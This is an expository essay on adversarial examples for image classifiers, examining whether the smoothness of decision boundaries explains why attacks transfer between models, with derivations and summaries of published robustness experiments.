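# Smooth decision boundaries and the transfer of adversarial examples between models

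## The argument and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a trained program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. In most of the research, the inputs are photographs, the classifier is a neural network, and the change is too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks and named it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Serban, Poll and Visser trace earlier attacks on simpler classifiers back to 2004 work on spam filters.

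The 2013 paper also reported that an example made to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training images. Researchers call this transfer. It means an attacker can prepare an example on their own model and then use it on a model they cannot inspect. Transfer is puzzling because two networks trained separately end up with different weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the attacker worked out the change to the image from only one network's weights.

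One explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models is that ordinary classifiers are smooth, meaning that their outputs change slowly around their inputs. On this account, an attack made on one model differs from the attack that another model would have yielded only by a little noise, which is too small to change the second model's label. But "smooth" can refer to several different properties, and it is easy to treat the difference between two attacks as random noise without noticing that they are not the same thing.

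### Boundaries and attacks

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A classifier labels every point in this space, including the vast majority that look like static, which divides the space into regions. A decision boundary is a surface where the label changes. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) treats a classification model as a function defined by its decision boundaries, and adds that genuine images often lie very close to a boundary in pixel space. A short step in the right direction takes such an image across the boundary and produces an adversarial example.

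An attacker finds the direction by using the loss function, as training does. A network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f(x)$ the label the classifier gives, and $\delta$ the perturbation, which is the change added to the image. The attacker wants $f(x+\delta)\neq y$ with $\delta$ small, where the size of $\delta$ is measured by a chosen norm. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.

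The cheapest recipe takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computed the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value, and moved every value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

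An iterative attack does the same in many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that the total change never exceeds $\varepsilon$. Szegedy and colleagues instead searched for the smallest perturbation that gives the image a chosen wrong label $t$, minimising $\|\delta\|$ subject to $f(x+\delta)=t$, with $x+\delta$ still a valid image.

A successful search for the shortest perturbation stops just beyond the decision boundary, while an attack with a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ keeps perturbing the input after the label has changed and can end up much further past the boundary.

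### Transfer, and how often it happens

The attacker makes the adversarial example on the source model, which many papers call the "surrogate", and then gives it to a separately trained target model. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) define untargeted transfer as the case where the example fools the source model and the target model also gives it a wrong label, whatever that label is. Targeted transfer requires both models to give the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

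According to *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), an adversarial example transfers exactly when the original and altered inputs lie on different sides of one of the target model's decision boundaries. This is correct, provided the target classified the original correctly, but it doesn't explain why a path that crosses one model's boundary should also cross the other's.

How often adversarial examples transfer depends greatly on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type images, using ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the source. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 of 255 levels. The table's last column gives the lowest and highest success rates across seven targets without special defences: three convolutional networks and four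 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Attack | Success on the source | Success on the seven targets |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 11.9–54.6% |
| Untargeted, ten plain steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 7.5–36.5% |
| Untargeted, ten steps with randomly perturbed and transformed copies (OPS) | 99.8% | 90.6–98.8% |
| Targeted, 300 steps that raise the chosen class's raw score (Logit) | 57.2% | 2.4–24.7% |
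| Targeted, 300 steps with learned image transformations (L2T) | 100.0% | 41.5–93.6% |

The lowest figure in each row is for the same target, a transformer called ViT. More surprisingly, the plain ten-step attack, which almost never fails on the source, does worse than the crude one-step attack on all seven targets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps fit the example to peculiarities of the source. Any explanation of transfer has to allow for success rates that range from near zero to near certainty across these pairings.

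Rates from different papers may not be directly comparable. Wang and colleagues report the share of all images that the target mislabels. The fooling rate in the survey by Gu and colleagues excludes examples that failed to fool the source. The one-step attack fails on the source about half the time, so the two methods could give quite different rates for it.

### The argument in three premises

Take one image $x$, a perturbation $\delta_S$ made on the source, and the perturbation $\delta_T$ that the same recipe would have yielded on the target. The argument from smoothness then runs:

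1. Small random noise, added to an input near the training data, rarely changes the label.
2. The same holds near an adversarial example: small random noise rarely changes the wrong label either.
3. The source's example equals an attack on the target plus a displacement, and the target treats that displacement as noise.

Conclusion: the target gives the source's example a wrong label too.

In symbols, premise 3 begins from

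$$x+\delta_S = (x+\delta_T) + d, \qquad d=\delta_S-\delta_T,$$

where $d$ is the displacement. The equation is true of any two perturbations whatever, so it can't explain anything by itself. The work is in the claim that the target treats $d$ as noise. Noise is a random draw. The displacement is one particular vector, left over from two searches that both went looking for unusual directions. And anyone who accepts premise 1 has already accepted that direction matters a great deal, because an adversarial perturbation no longer than the noise does what the noise almost never does. A short displacement is therefore not enough. It also has to avoid pointing back across the target's boundary.

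$\delta_T$ must also come from a fixed procedure. If it could be any successful attack on the target, the argument would be circular, because whenever an example transfers, $\delta_S$ is itself a successful attack on the target, and $d$ could be zero. With the procedure fixed, the two perturbations can differ by a measurable amount. Gu and colleagues describe a measure from Liang and colleagues (2021) that uses a similar comparison. It divides the change that the source's perturbation causes in the target's output by the change that the target's own perturbation causes.

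With the recipe fixed, the argument also predicts more than a mistake. If noise rarely changes the wrong label at $x+\delta_T$, and $d$ acts like noise, then the target should give the source's example the *same* wrong label that it gives its own. Targeted attacks put this to the test, since the recipe aims at one label on both models. The 2.4–24.7% for the simpler targeted attack in the benchmark suggests that, for such examples, either the wrong label is fragile or the displacement is unlike noise. (Part of the shortfall is plainer: that attack missed its chosen label on the source itself in over 40% of cases.)

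The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, as long as premise 2 holds for the target. Premise 1 is a reason to believe premise 2, because if labels are stable around ordinary inputs, they may be stable nearly everywhere. That is a guess about regions with no training data, and it could be wrong even if premise 1 is true.

### Where the steps come from

Laid out as a chain like this, the argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from papers whose authors disagreed about the geometry.

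Szegedy and colleagues stated the smoothness assumption to reject it for deep networks. In their version, every point within a small enough radius of a training input should get the correct label with high probability. Adversarial examples contradict that version but not premise 1, which covers only most nearby points, and the 2013 paper contrasted its adversarial examples with Gaussian noise (independent bell-curve noise on each pixel). They described these examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom finds. This description fits premise 1 well but fits premise 2 less easily. If a pocket is narrow in every direction, a little noise will move the example out of it, and a second model would need a pocket in almost exactly the same place to misclassify the same example.

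Goodfellow and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a linear model, which computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the $n$ pixel values. Adding the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ but raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. With $n$ in the tens of thousands, many invisible changes to pixels add up to a large change in the sum. They argued that deep networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen.

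It follows that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because any perturbation works if it is long enough and has a positive dot product with the gradient (that is, points less than 90 degrees away from it). When the authors varied $\varepsilon$ along the direction of the one-step attack, they found adversarial examples in contiguous stretches. They inferred that an input which fools one classifier has a fairly high chance of fooling another. This is close to premise 2, but the regions are broad for a different reason, which is that a linear model gives the wrong label to everything on the far side of a flat boundary. To explain why models often agree on *which* wrong label to give, they added a separate hypothesis, that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier.

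A year later, *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) came closest to stating the whole chain. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images and concluded that many of them lie in fairly dense regions. They wrote that this helps to explain transfer, because "slightly different classification boundaries stay confounded by the dense adversarial regions". In their explanation the boundary moves and the example stays fixed, whereas in premise 3 the example moves. The two descriptions are equivalent in one simple case, where the target's regions are the source's regions, all shifted by a small vector $s$. The target's label for the source's example is then the label that the source would give after moving the example by $-s$, so the example transfers if the source's wrong label survives that move. Two trained networks need not differ in this simple way.

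Five years later, Serban and colleagues still considered it unsettled whether adversarial examples lie in small pockets or large regions, and found no universally accepted explanation of why they exist. The conclusion also cannot hold for every pair of models, because *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives scenarios in which transfer does not occur. The same paper derives conditions on the data under which simple models must share adversarial examples.

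### Three things "smooth" can mean

People use the word "smooth" for three different properties, which toy examples are enough to distinguish. *Label stability* is the probability that the model's label for an input stays the same when random noise of a stated size is added. It is written $P[f(x+\eta)=f(x)]$, where $\eta$ is, for example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. *Boundary curvature* is how strongly the decision boundary bends near a point, and is zero for a flat boundary. *Loss smoothness* is how slowly the model's gradient changes as the input moves.

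A classifier can have a flat decision boundary and poor label stability. Suppose a linear classifier splits the plane along a straight line, which has zero curvature everywhere. If $x$ lies $0.1\sigma$ from the line, the noise leaves its label unchanged only about 54% of the time. At $3\sigma$ the figure is 99.9%, and the difference is due entirely to the distance from the boundary. Serban and colleagues cite results by Fawzi and colleagues in which low curvature went with greater robustness to adversarial examples, but that is a finding about particular classifiers and doesn't follow from the definitions.

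High stability can also go with a sharply bent boundary. Suppose a classifier gives label A to the whole plane except for a disc of radius 0.01, which gets label B, and $x$ is at distance 1 from the centre of the disc. The boundary of the disc has curvature 100 (one divided by the radius). With $\sigma=1$, noise moves $x$ into the disc about 3 times in 100,000, so the label at $x$ is extremely stable. A point that starts at the centre of the disc stays inside only about 5 times in 100,000 under the same noise. The disc is a small version of the pocket in the 2013 paper. If A is the correct label throughout, the centre is an adversarial example, premise 1 is true at $x$, and premise 2 is false where the argument needs it.

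The smoothness of the loss can change without changing any label. For example, suppose a classifier on a line gives label A when $x>0$, with score $kx$ and the usual logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-kx})$ for that label. At the boundary, the gradient of the loss changes at the rate $k^2/4$. Raising $k$ from 1 to 100 makes that rate 10,000 times as large but doesn't move the boundary or change the label of any point, so label stability and the curvature of the boundary stay the same.

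Premises 1 and 2 are claims only about label stability. Low curvature might be one reason they hold. Loss smoothness is not part of the argument as stated. If it affects transfer, it must do so in another way, most obviously by changing the gradients that the attacker follows on the source model and therefore the resulting perturbation.

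## Why small random noise rarely changes a classifier's label

Premise 1 is easiest to check where the decision boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at distance $r$ from an image $x$, and let $w$ be the arrow of length 1 that points from $x$ straight at it. Gaussian noise $\eta$ pushes the image in every direction at once, but only the push along $w$ brings it nearer to the boundary, so the label changes when $w\cdot\eta>r$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, and it has the same standard deviation along every other fixed direction, including $w$. This gives

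$$P[\text{label changes}] = P[w\cdot\eta>r]=\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$. The 54% and 99.9% in the earlier example of a straight line in the plane come from the same formula.

Surprisingly, the formula does not include the number of dimensions, even though the length of the noise depends heavily on it. From here on, $d$ is the number of dimensions, not the displacement in premise 3. The squared length of the noise is a sum of $d$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d=150{,}528$ and $\sqrt d\approx 388$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and the boundary at distance $r=1$, the noise is about 194 times as long as the distance to the boundary, yet it changes the label with probability only $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%.

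Yet the same image is only 1 unit away from an error. The noise moves the image by only about 0.5 in each of 150,528 perpendicular directions, including the one that leads straight to the boundary, while an attacker moves it only in that direction. A random step from $x$ would typically have to be several hundred units long to bring the image 1 unit closer to the boundary. The $\sqrt d$ law states that random noise has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to have a substantial chance of changing the label. At $\sigma=r$, where the noise is 388 times as long, the label still changes only 16% of the time, and with a single flat boundary this figure never exceeds half, however large the noise.

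The probability depends only on the ratio $r/\sigma$, so it is the same whatever units the pixel values use. But the units determine which values of $\sigma$ count as small. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ is invisible if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but it nearly hides the picture if they run from 0 to 1.

### When the boundary bends

Even a very slight curve in the decision boundary can make small random noise likely to change the label. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label only inside a ball of radius 10,000, and the image $x$ lies 1 unit inside the surface. Over a sideways distance of 10, the surface departs from a flat plane by 0.005, too little to see in a plot. But noise with $\sigma=0.5$ moves the image 194 units, nearly all of it sideways, and over that distance the surface curves inwards by about 1.9. That is more than the 1 unit between $x$ and the surface, so the noise changes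 the label about 96% of the time. With a radius of 1,000,000, it does so only 2.5% of the time, almost the same as with a flat boundary.

If the wrong label instead fills the inside of the first ball and $x$ sits 1 unit outside, the surface curves away from the image, and the noise changes the label about 4 times in a billion. Curvature can therefore make a label more or less stable, depending on which way the boundary bends. The effects of bends in different directions add up, and bends of opposite sign cancel.

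Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a guarantee that holds even in the worst case, where every bend in the boundary is toward the input. To measure curvature, they considered each point on the boundary between two classes and found the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays within one class. They did this on both sides of the boundary and defined the curvature as $\kappa=1/q$, where $q$ is the smallest radius of any of these balls.

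Their theorem covers more than random noise. They let an attacker search for the shortest fooling perturbation, but only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, which is a flat slice through the input space in randomly chosen directions. With $m=1$ the attacker has a single random direction and can only choose how far to go along it. With $m=d$ this is an ordinary attack. If the boundary is flat, the shortest fooling perturbation in the subspace has length of about

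$$\sqrt{d/m}\;r.$$

The proof rests on one fact about projections. The slice contains only a part of the arrow $w$, and the length of that part is typically about $\sqrt{m/d}$. Every unit of movement inside the slice therefore gains only $\sqrt{m/d}$ units towards the boundary, and the attacker has to go $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far. For curved boundaries the same law holds, up to constants, provided that

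$$\kappa\, r\le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and depends on $m$ and on how much risk of failure one accepts. For a single random direction and the image size above, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least 750,000 times the distance $r$. That fits the example of the ball, where a radius of 10,000 was far too small and 1,000,000 was enough. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes taken separately, so it permits the sharp corners where several classes meet.

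Because of the square root, an attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions, picked at random, needs a perturbation just 10 times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too faint to notice. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of restricted attack with a subspace built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. Its dimension was about 1/228 of the full one, yet it contained an imperceptible pattern that made a network label an image as a pineapple. This is a reason for caution about premise 3, because even a little searching removes much of the protection that pure randomness gives.

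Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks. Two were versions of LeNet, a small network, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes). The other two were larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the shortest perturbation in a random subspace with the shortest one overall. On average, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted $\sqrt{d/m}$ for every subspace size they tried, down to $m=d/100$. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the digit network at the smallest subspace size.

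That is a close fit, but $m=d/100$ is still about 1,500 dimensions for an ImageNet picture, and premise 1 is about a single random direction ($m=1$). The theorem is loose at $m=1$. With the paper's constants at a risk setting of 0.05, the bounds for a flat boundary run from about 0.3 to 33 times $\sqrt d\,r$, because a random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary. Premise 1 needs only the lower bound. The paper also plots two-dimensional sections of the boundaries, which are nearly straight except at the corners between classes. The curvature measured from one set of these plots was low enough for the theorem to apply at $m=d/1000$, though the paper notes that this isn't the same quantity as the $\kappa$ in the proof. Experiments that add the noise and count the changed labels give better evidence for single random directions.

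### Noise that is not Gaussian

Noise from a faulty sensor may spoil a few pixels completely, while noise from rounding shifts every pixel a little. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the law to such cases. They replaced the curvature condition with a looser one, that the boundary lies between two parallel planes near the closest boundary point. They then asked how much a given type of noise must be scaled up to change the label with a chosen probability.

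For noise that shifts each pixel independently within a fixed limit, the noise has to exceed the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of the order of

$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2},$$

with both sizes in the maximum norm. Here $w$ may have any length, $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and $\|w\|_2$ is its Euclidean length. If $w$ points in a random direction, the ratio is of the order of $\sqrt d$, as before. But if the classifier looks at one pixel only, the ratio is 1 and the protection is gone, because the noise now acts on a problem with a single dimension. So for this kind of noise the high dimension of the image isn't enough. The classifier also has to spread its attention over many pixels. Noise confined to a few pixels gives a slightly larger factor for a random $w$, of the order of $\sqrt{d\ln d}$.

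Gaussian noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. Its effect on the label then depends on its strength along $w$. If the total strength of the noise stays fixed and its directions have no special relation to $w$, the factor is again about $\sqrt d$, but noise concentrated along $w$ would be nearly as effective as an attack.

With one constant, fitted on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and left unchanged, the theory predicted well how much noise of each type would change 1.5% of VGG-19's labels on 200 ImageNet photographs. Treating rounding as noise also gave a prediction of how coarsely a picture can be encoded before VGG-19 changes its label. Measurements on 8,000 images roughly agreed with this prediction, and most images kept their label at only 3 bits, even though the damage was easy to see.

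Franceschi and colleagues also added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 images. The factor should have stayed between $\tfrac12\sqrt d$ and $2\sqrt d$, but it could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels, which means that the network was more stable than predicted. They suspect this happened because white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions aren't random relative to the decision boundary. In principle, noise that lines up with what the network uses could instead make it less stable than predicted.

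### Reading the distance off the error rate

The flat formula also works backwards. If noise of a known strength changes the label with probability $\mu$, and $\mu$ is below one half, a flat boundary must lie at distance

$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the error rate in noise to ask whether adversarial examples are closer than one should expect. If the boundary is flat, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, puts it about 0.23 from the image. For CIFAR-10, where $d=3{,}072$, the noise has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. A test showing 99% accuracy in noise therefore gives enough information to predict the adversarial example.

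They checked this on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which 1% of noisy copies got a wrong label, then searched for the nearest error with an iterative attack. Most images fell close to the line that a flat boundary predicts, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. If the boundaries had curved inwards around the images, like the ball of radius 10,000, much weaker noise would have caused errors than the distance to the boundary suggested.

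The fit was loosest for a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, whose nearest errors were further away than its error rate in noise predicted. A similar network for handwritten digits did not follow the pattern at all, because training had made it resist small adversarial perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise. An attack finds an error but not necessarily the nearest one, so any of the measured distances may be too long.

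A single image can also deviate from the averages. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.08$ were labeled "miniature poodle", so the boundary with that class would be 0.246 away if it were flat. A targeted attack found an image with that label at a distance of 0.189, which is reasonably close. But an untargeted attack on the same photograph found an image labeled "indri" at 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, 38% of noisy copies would cross it. Either the photograph's label is much less stable under noise than the poodle rate suggests, or the boundary with the indri class bends away quickly.

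Suppose a classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary, gives a wrong label to a fraction $\mu<\tfrac12$ of an image's noisy copies. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For example, if a classifier has 99% label stability at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. This limit follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that a flat boundary keeps errors as far from the typical noisy copy as the error rate allows. Five networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the limit. In many dimensions, high label stability and nearby errors occur together unless the stability is nearly perfect.

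Networks can still misclassify many images when the noise is stronger. On a standard benchmark of corrupted ImageNet pictures, an ordinary Inception v3 network classified only 40.3% correctly under Gaussian noise, averaged over five levels of severity. Training with noise raised this to 67.5%. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with noise of $\sigma=0.15$ classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Premise 1 therefore applies only to small noise, and how small the noise must be depends on the network and the image.

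### Noise of a fixed length

Label changes can become far rarer than 2.3%, depending on what one holds fixed as the dimension grows. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, drew random perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius $R$ around the image. They proved that, for a flat boundary at distance $r\le R$,

$$P[\text{label changes}]\le\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

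This bound shrinks exponentially with the dimension, whereas $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ doesn't depend on the dimension. The two results are compatible because noise with a fixed $\sigma$ per pixel gets longer as pixels are added, while noise of a fixed length gets weaker in each pixel. For the image of 150,528 dimensions with $r=1$, a radius of 194 gives a bound of 6.8%, which is consistent with the 2.3% above. A radius of 10 gives a bound below $10^{-300}$, so random sampling would effectively never find the adversarial example, even though the perturbations are 10 times as long as necessary.

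Sutton and colleagues first found an adversarial perturbation for each image by moving along the gradient until the label changed. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network on each pair of classes, and the table gives medians over a selection of pairs. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made networks and 20,480 images. The last three columns give the share of attackable images whose label changed under *at least one* of the 2,000 draws, so the chance that any single draw changes a label can be far lower.

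| Test images | Dimensions | Attackable | Noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

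Random noise twice the length of the adversarial perturbation almost never changes the classifier's label. The results also change in the direction the theorem predicts between small images and ImageNet.

At 10 times the length, however, noise changed far more labels than a flat boundary would allow. For CIFAR-10, the theorem puts the chance of a changed label below one in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should change almost no labels, but they changed the labels of 40.6% of the images. This may be partly because the attack searched along a single line, which tends to overestimate the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about 0.6 of the measured one, a flat boundary would produce a changed label for roughly half of the images. For ImageNet, the overestimate would have to be about elevenfold in the few images affected. That is possible for images that lie almost on a boundary,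 since the search for the smaller datasets moved in steps of about 0.02 and couldn't detect a boundary closer than that. Curvature could also explain the excess, and these figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The theorem gives no protection when two classes fill the two halves of a ball and meet along the flat face with no gap between them. In high dimensions, almost all of each half lies close to the face, at a typical distance proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. Noise of a fixed length moves a point towards the face by an amount that is also proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, so the chance of a changed label stays roughly constant as $d$ grows. If a gap of any fixed width separates the classes, the chance falls to zero, because the movement towards the face shrinks while the gap stays the same. Sutton and colleagues conclude that a small gap between the data and the boundary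 prevents random sampling from revealing adversarial examples. Premise 1 therefore requires both a nearly flat boundary and some distance between that boundary and typical images.

Papers give different impressions of whether training with noise pushes the boundary further away. Sutton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that even strong noise in training didn't significantly reduce the share of attackable images, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in resistance to attacks. The two groups measured different things, and an image can move further from the boundary while remaining within an attacker's reach.

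### Stability does not follow from accuracy

Part of the reason the boundaries of such complicated functions are nearly flat on this scale may be present before training. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, studied untrained networks with random weights. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. This gives the unit a kink, so the gradient of the whole network can jump as the input moves. They proved that with a fixed number of layers, and with layer widths that don't differ too much, these jumps are small compared with the gradient itself throughout a large ball around the input. Within that ball the network is close to a linear function with random weights, so a short step along the gradient, of the order of $1/\sqrt d$ times the length of the input, changes the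 sign of the output.

This supports premise 1 less strongly than it may seem to. The theorem shows that a short adversarial step exists, and a nearly constant gradient is enough to prove that. Random noise moves the input much farther, so even a small change in the gradient can add up to a large change in the output. The proof also requires layers far wider than those of any real network. The narrowest layer's width has to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers.

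Depth matters too. When the number of layers grows as a power of the input dimension, random networks can become practically constant functions, whose output neither noise nor an attacker can change. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Their result does give a reason to think that stability under noise depends partly on how people build networks, and not only on what the networks learn.

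*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested an ordinary ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92.0% of test images correctly, and 87.3% after random noise shifted each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels. The paper also used a second network, a PixelCNN, which estimates how probable an image is, given the images it was trained on. Its output is in bits per dimension, and a higher number means a less probable image.

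The PixelCNN could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5 bits, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. So Song and colleagues defined a new classifier. If an image scores below 4.5, it returns the ResNet's label. Otherwise it returns one of the ten labels at random. Its expected accuracy on clean images is

$$0.92\times0.9825+0.10\times0.0175\approx90.6\%,$$

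and on the noisy images

$$0.873\times0.0126+0.10\times0.9874\approx11.0\%,$$

barely better than guessing. The calculation assumes that the ResNet is equally accurate on images above and below the threshold, but no plausible correction would close a gap of almost 80 points.

This classifier is a decisive counterexample, even though nobody would train it on purpose and it needs a second network to recognise the noise. Test accuracy depends only on how a classifier labels images like those in the test set, and almost no noisy image is like them, even when the noise is faint. A classifier can therefore label noisy images in any way and lose almost no accuracy. If the ordinary ResNet keeps its labels under noise, something other than test accuracy must explain it. Song and colleagues suggest its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function that its architecture and training favour.

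Premise 1 is an observed regularity in trained networks, and it could fail in a network built or trained differently. All the deep networks in the experiments above are convolutional. The vision transformers among the targets in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues may well behave the same way, but confirming that would need separate measurements. The regularity also concerns only ordinary images, and premise 2 is about adversarial ones.

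## Whether adversarial examples themselves withstand noise

Premise 2 concerns the adversarial example that an attack on the target itself would yield, and says that a little noise rarely changes its wrong label. The flat-boundary formula for ordinary images applies here too, with the starting point on the other side. If the example lies at depth $m$ beyond a flat decision boundary, noise restores the old label only when it moves the example back by more than $m$. The wrong label therefore survives with probability

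$$\Phi(m/\sigma).$$

The probability that the wrong label survives the noise is 50% at a depth of $m=0$ past the boundary, 84% at $m=\sigma$ and 98% at $m=2\sigma$. A search for the shortest perturbation stops at a depth of almost zero, so even weak noise undoes its result about half the time. An attack with a fixed budget can go deeper. If the boundary is at distance $r$ from the original image and the attack continues straight to $2r$, the wrong label is as stable as the correct label was. Premise 2 can therefore be false for one attack and true for another on the same network.

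The argument requires an adversarial example to be only slightly past the boundary. In premise 3, the noise represents the difference between two perturbations. If these are perpendicular and equally long, their difference is $\sqrt2$ times as long as either one. Noise of that length in an image of 150,528 dimensions has a $\sigma$ of only 1/274 of the perturbation's length. An example that overshoots the boundary by 0.73% of its own perturbation is therefore at depth $2\sigma$ and keeps its wrong label 98% of the time under this noise. The $\sqrt d$ law thus makes adversarial images robust to noise, as it does ordinary images.

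All this assumes one flat boundary, but an adversarial region may have boundaries on several sides. If an adversarial example lies in a slab between two parallel boundaries, at distances $m_1$ and $m_2$ from them, noise leaves the wrong label unchanged with probability $\Phi(m_1/\sigma)+\Phi(m_2/\sigma)-1$. This probability is 95% halfway across a slab $4\sigma$ thick. With ten mutually perpendicular boundaries, each at distance $2\sigma$, it falls to 79%, and with a hundred it falls to 10%.

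A bend can do more damage, for the same reason as around an ordinary image. If the wrong label fills a very large ball of radius $R$ and the example lies at depth $m$ inside it, sideways movement takes about $d\sigma^2/(2R)$ off the depth, and survival becomes roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}-\frac{d\,\sigma}{2R}\right),$$

which can be close to zero. Behind a single flat boundary it never drops below one half, so a much lower survival rate is a sign that the region bends around the example or has other sides nearby.

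### Adding noise to adversarial images

In 2015, Tabacof and Valle ran the most direct test of premise 2. They used three classifiers: a linear one and a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits), and OverFeat, a large convolutional network for ImageNet. They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For ImageNet, they used five photographs from each of five classes, such as banana and volcano, and chose five wrong labels for each photograph, such as lemur and safe. They searched for the shortest perturbation that would make the classifier give the chosen label.

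They then made 100 noisy copies of each adversarial image and each original at every noise strength. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the perturbation's pixel values, so the noise's standard deviation ranged from about 0.18 to 5.7 times that of the pixel values. At a variance ratio of 1, the noise is about as long as the perturbation. The perpendicular displacement above corresponds to a ratio of 2.

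The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation to move all the adversarial images out of their regions, especially on ImageNet. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. These results are the evidence for their explanation of transfer, but they did not measure transfer itself by testing images made on one network on another.

This result is weaker evidence about the thickness of these regions than it seems. OverFeat's input has 146,523 dimensions, so even at a ratio of 32, $\sigma$ is only about 1/68 of the perturbation's length. If the boundary is flat, an adversarial image that lies past it by 3% of that length would survive the strongest noise in the experiment 98% of the time. An approximate search for the shortest perturbation could easily overshoot by a percent or two. The adversarial image may therefore lie very close to the region's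 edge, whether the region is thick or thin. This hardly matters for premise 2, because the argument needs only a small depth.

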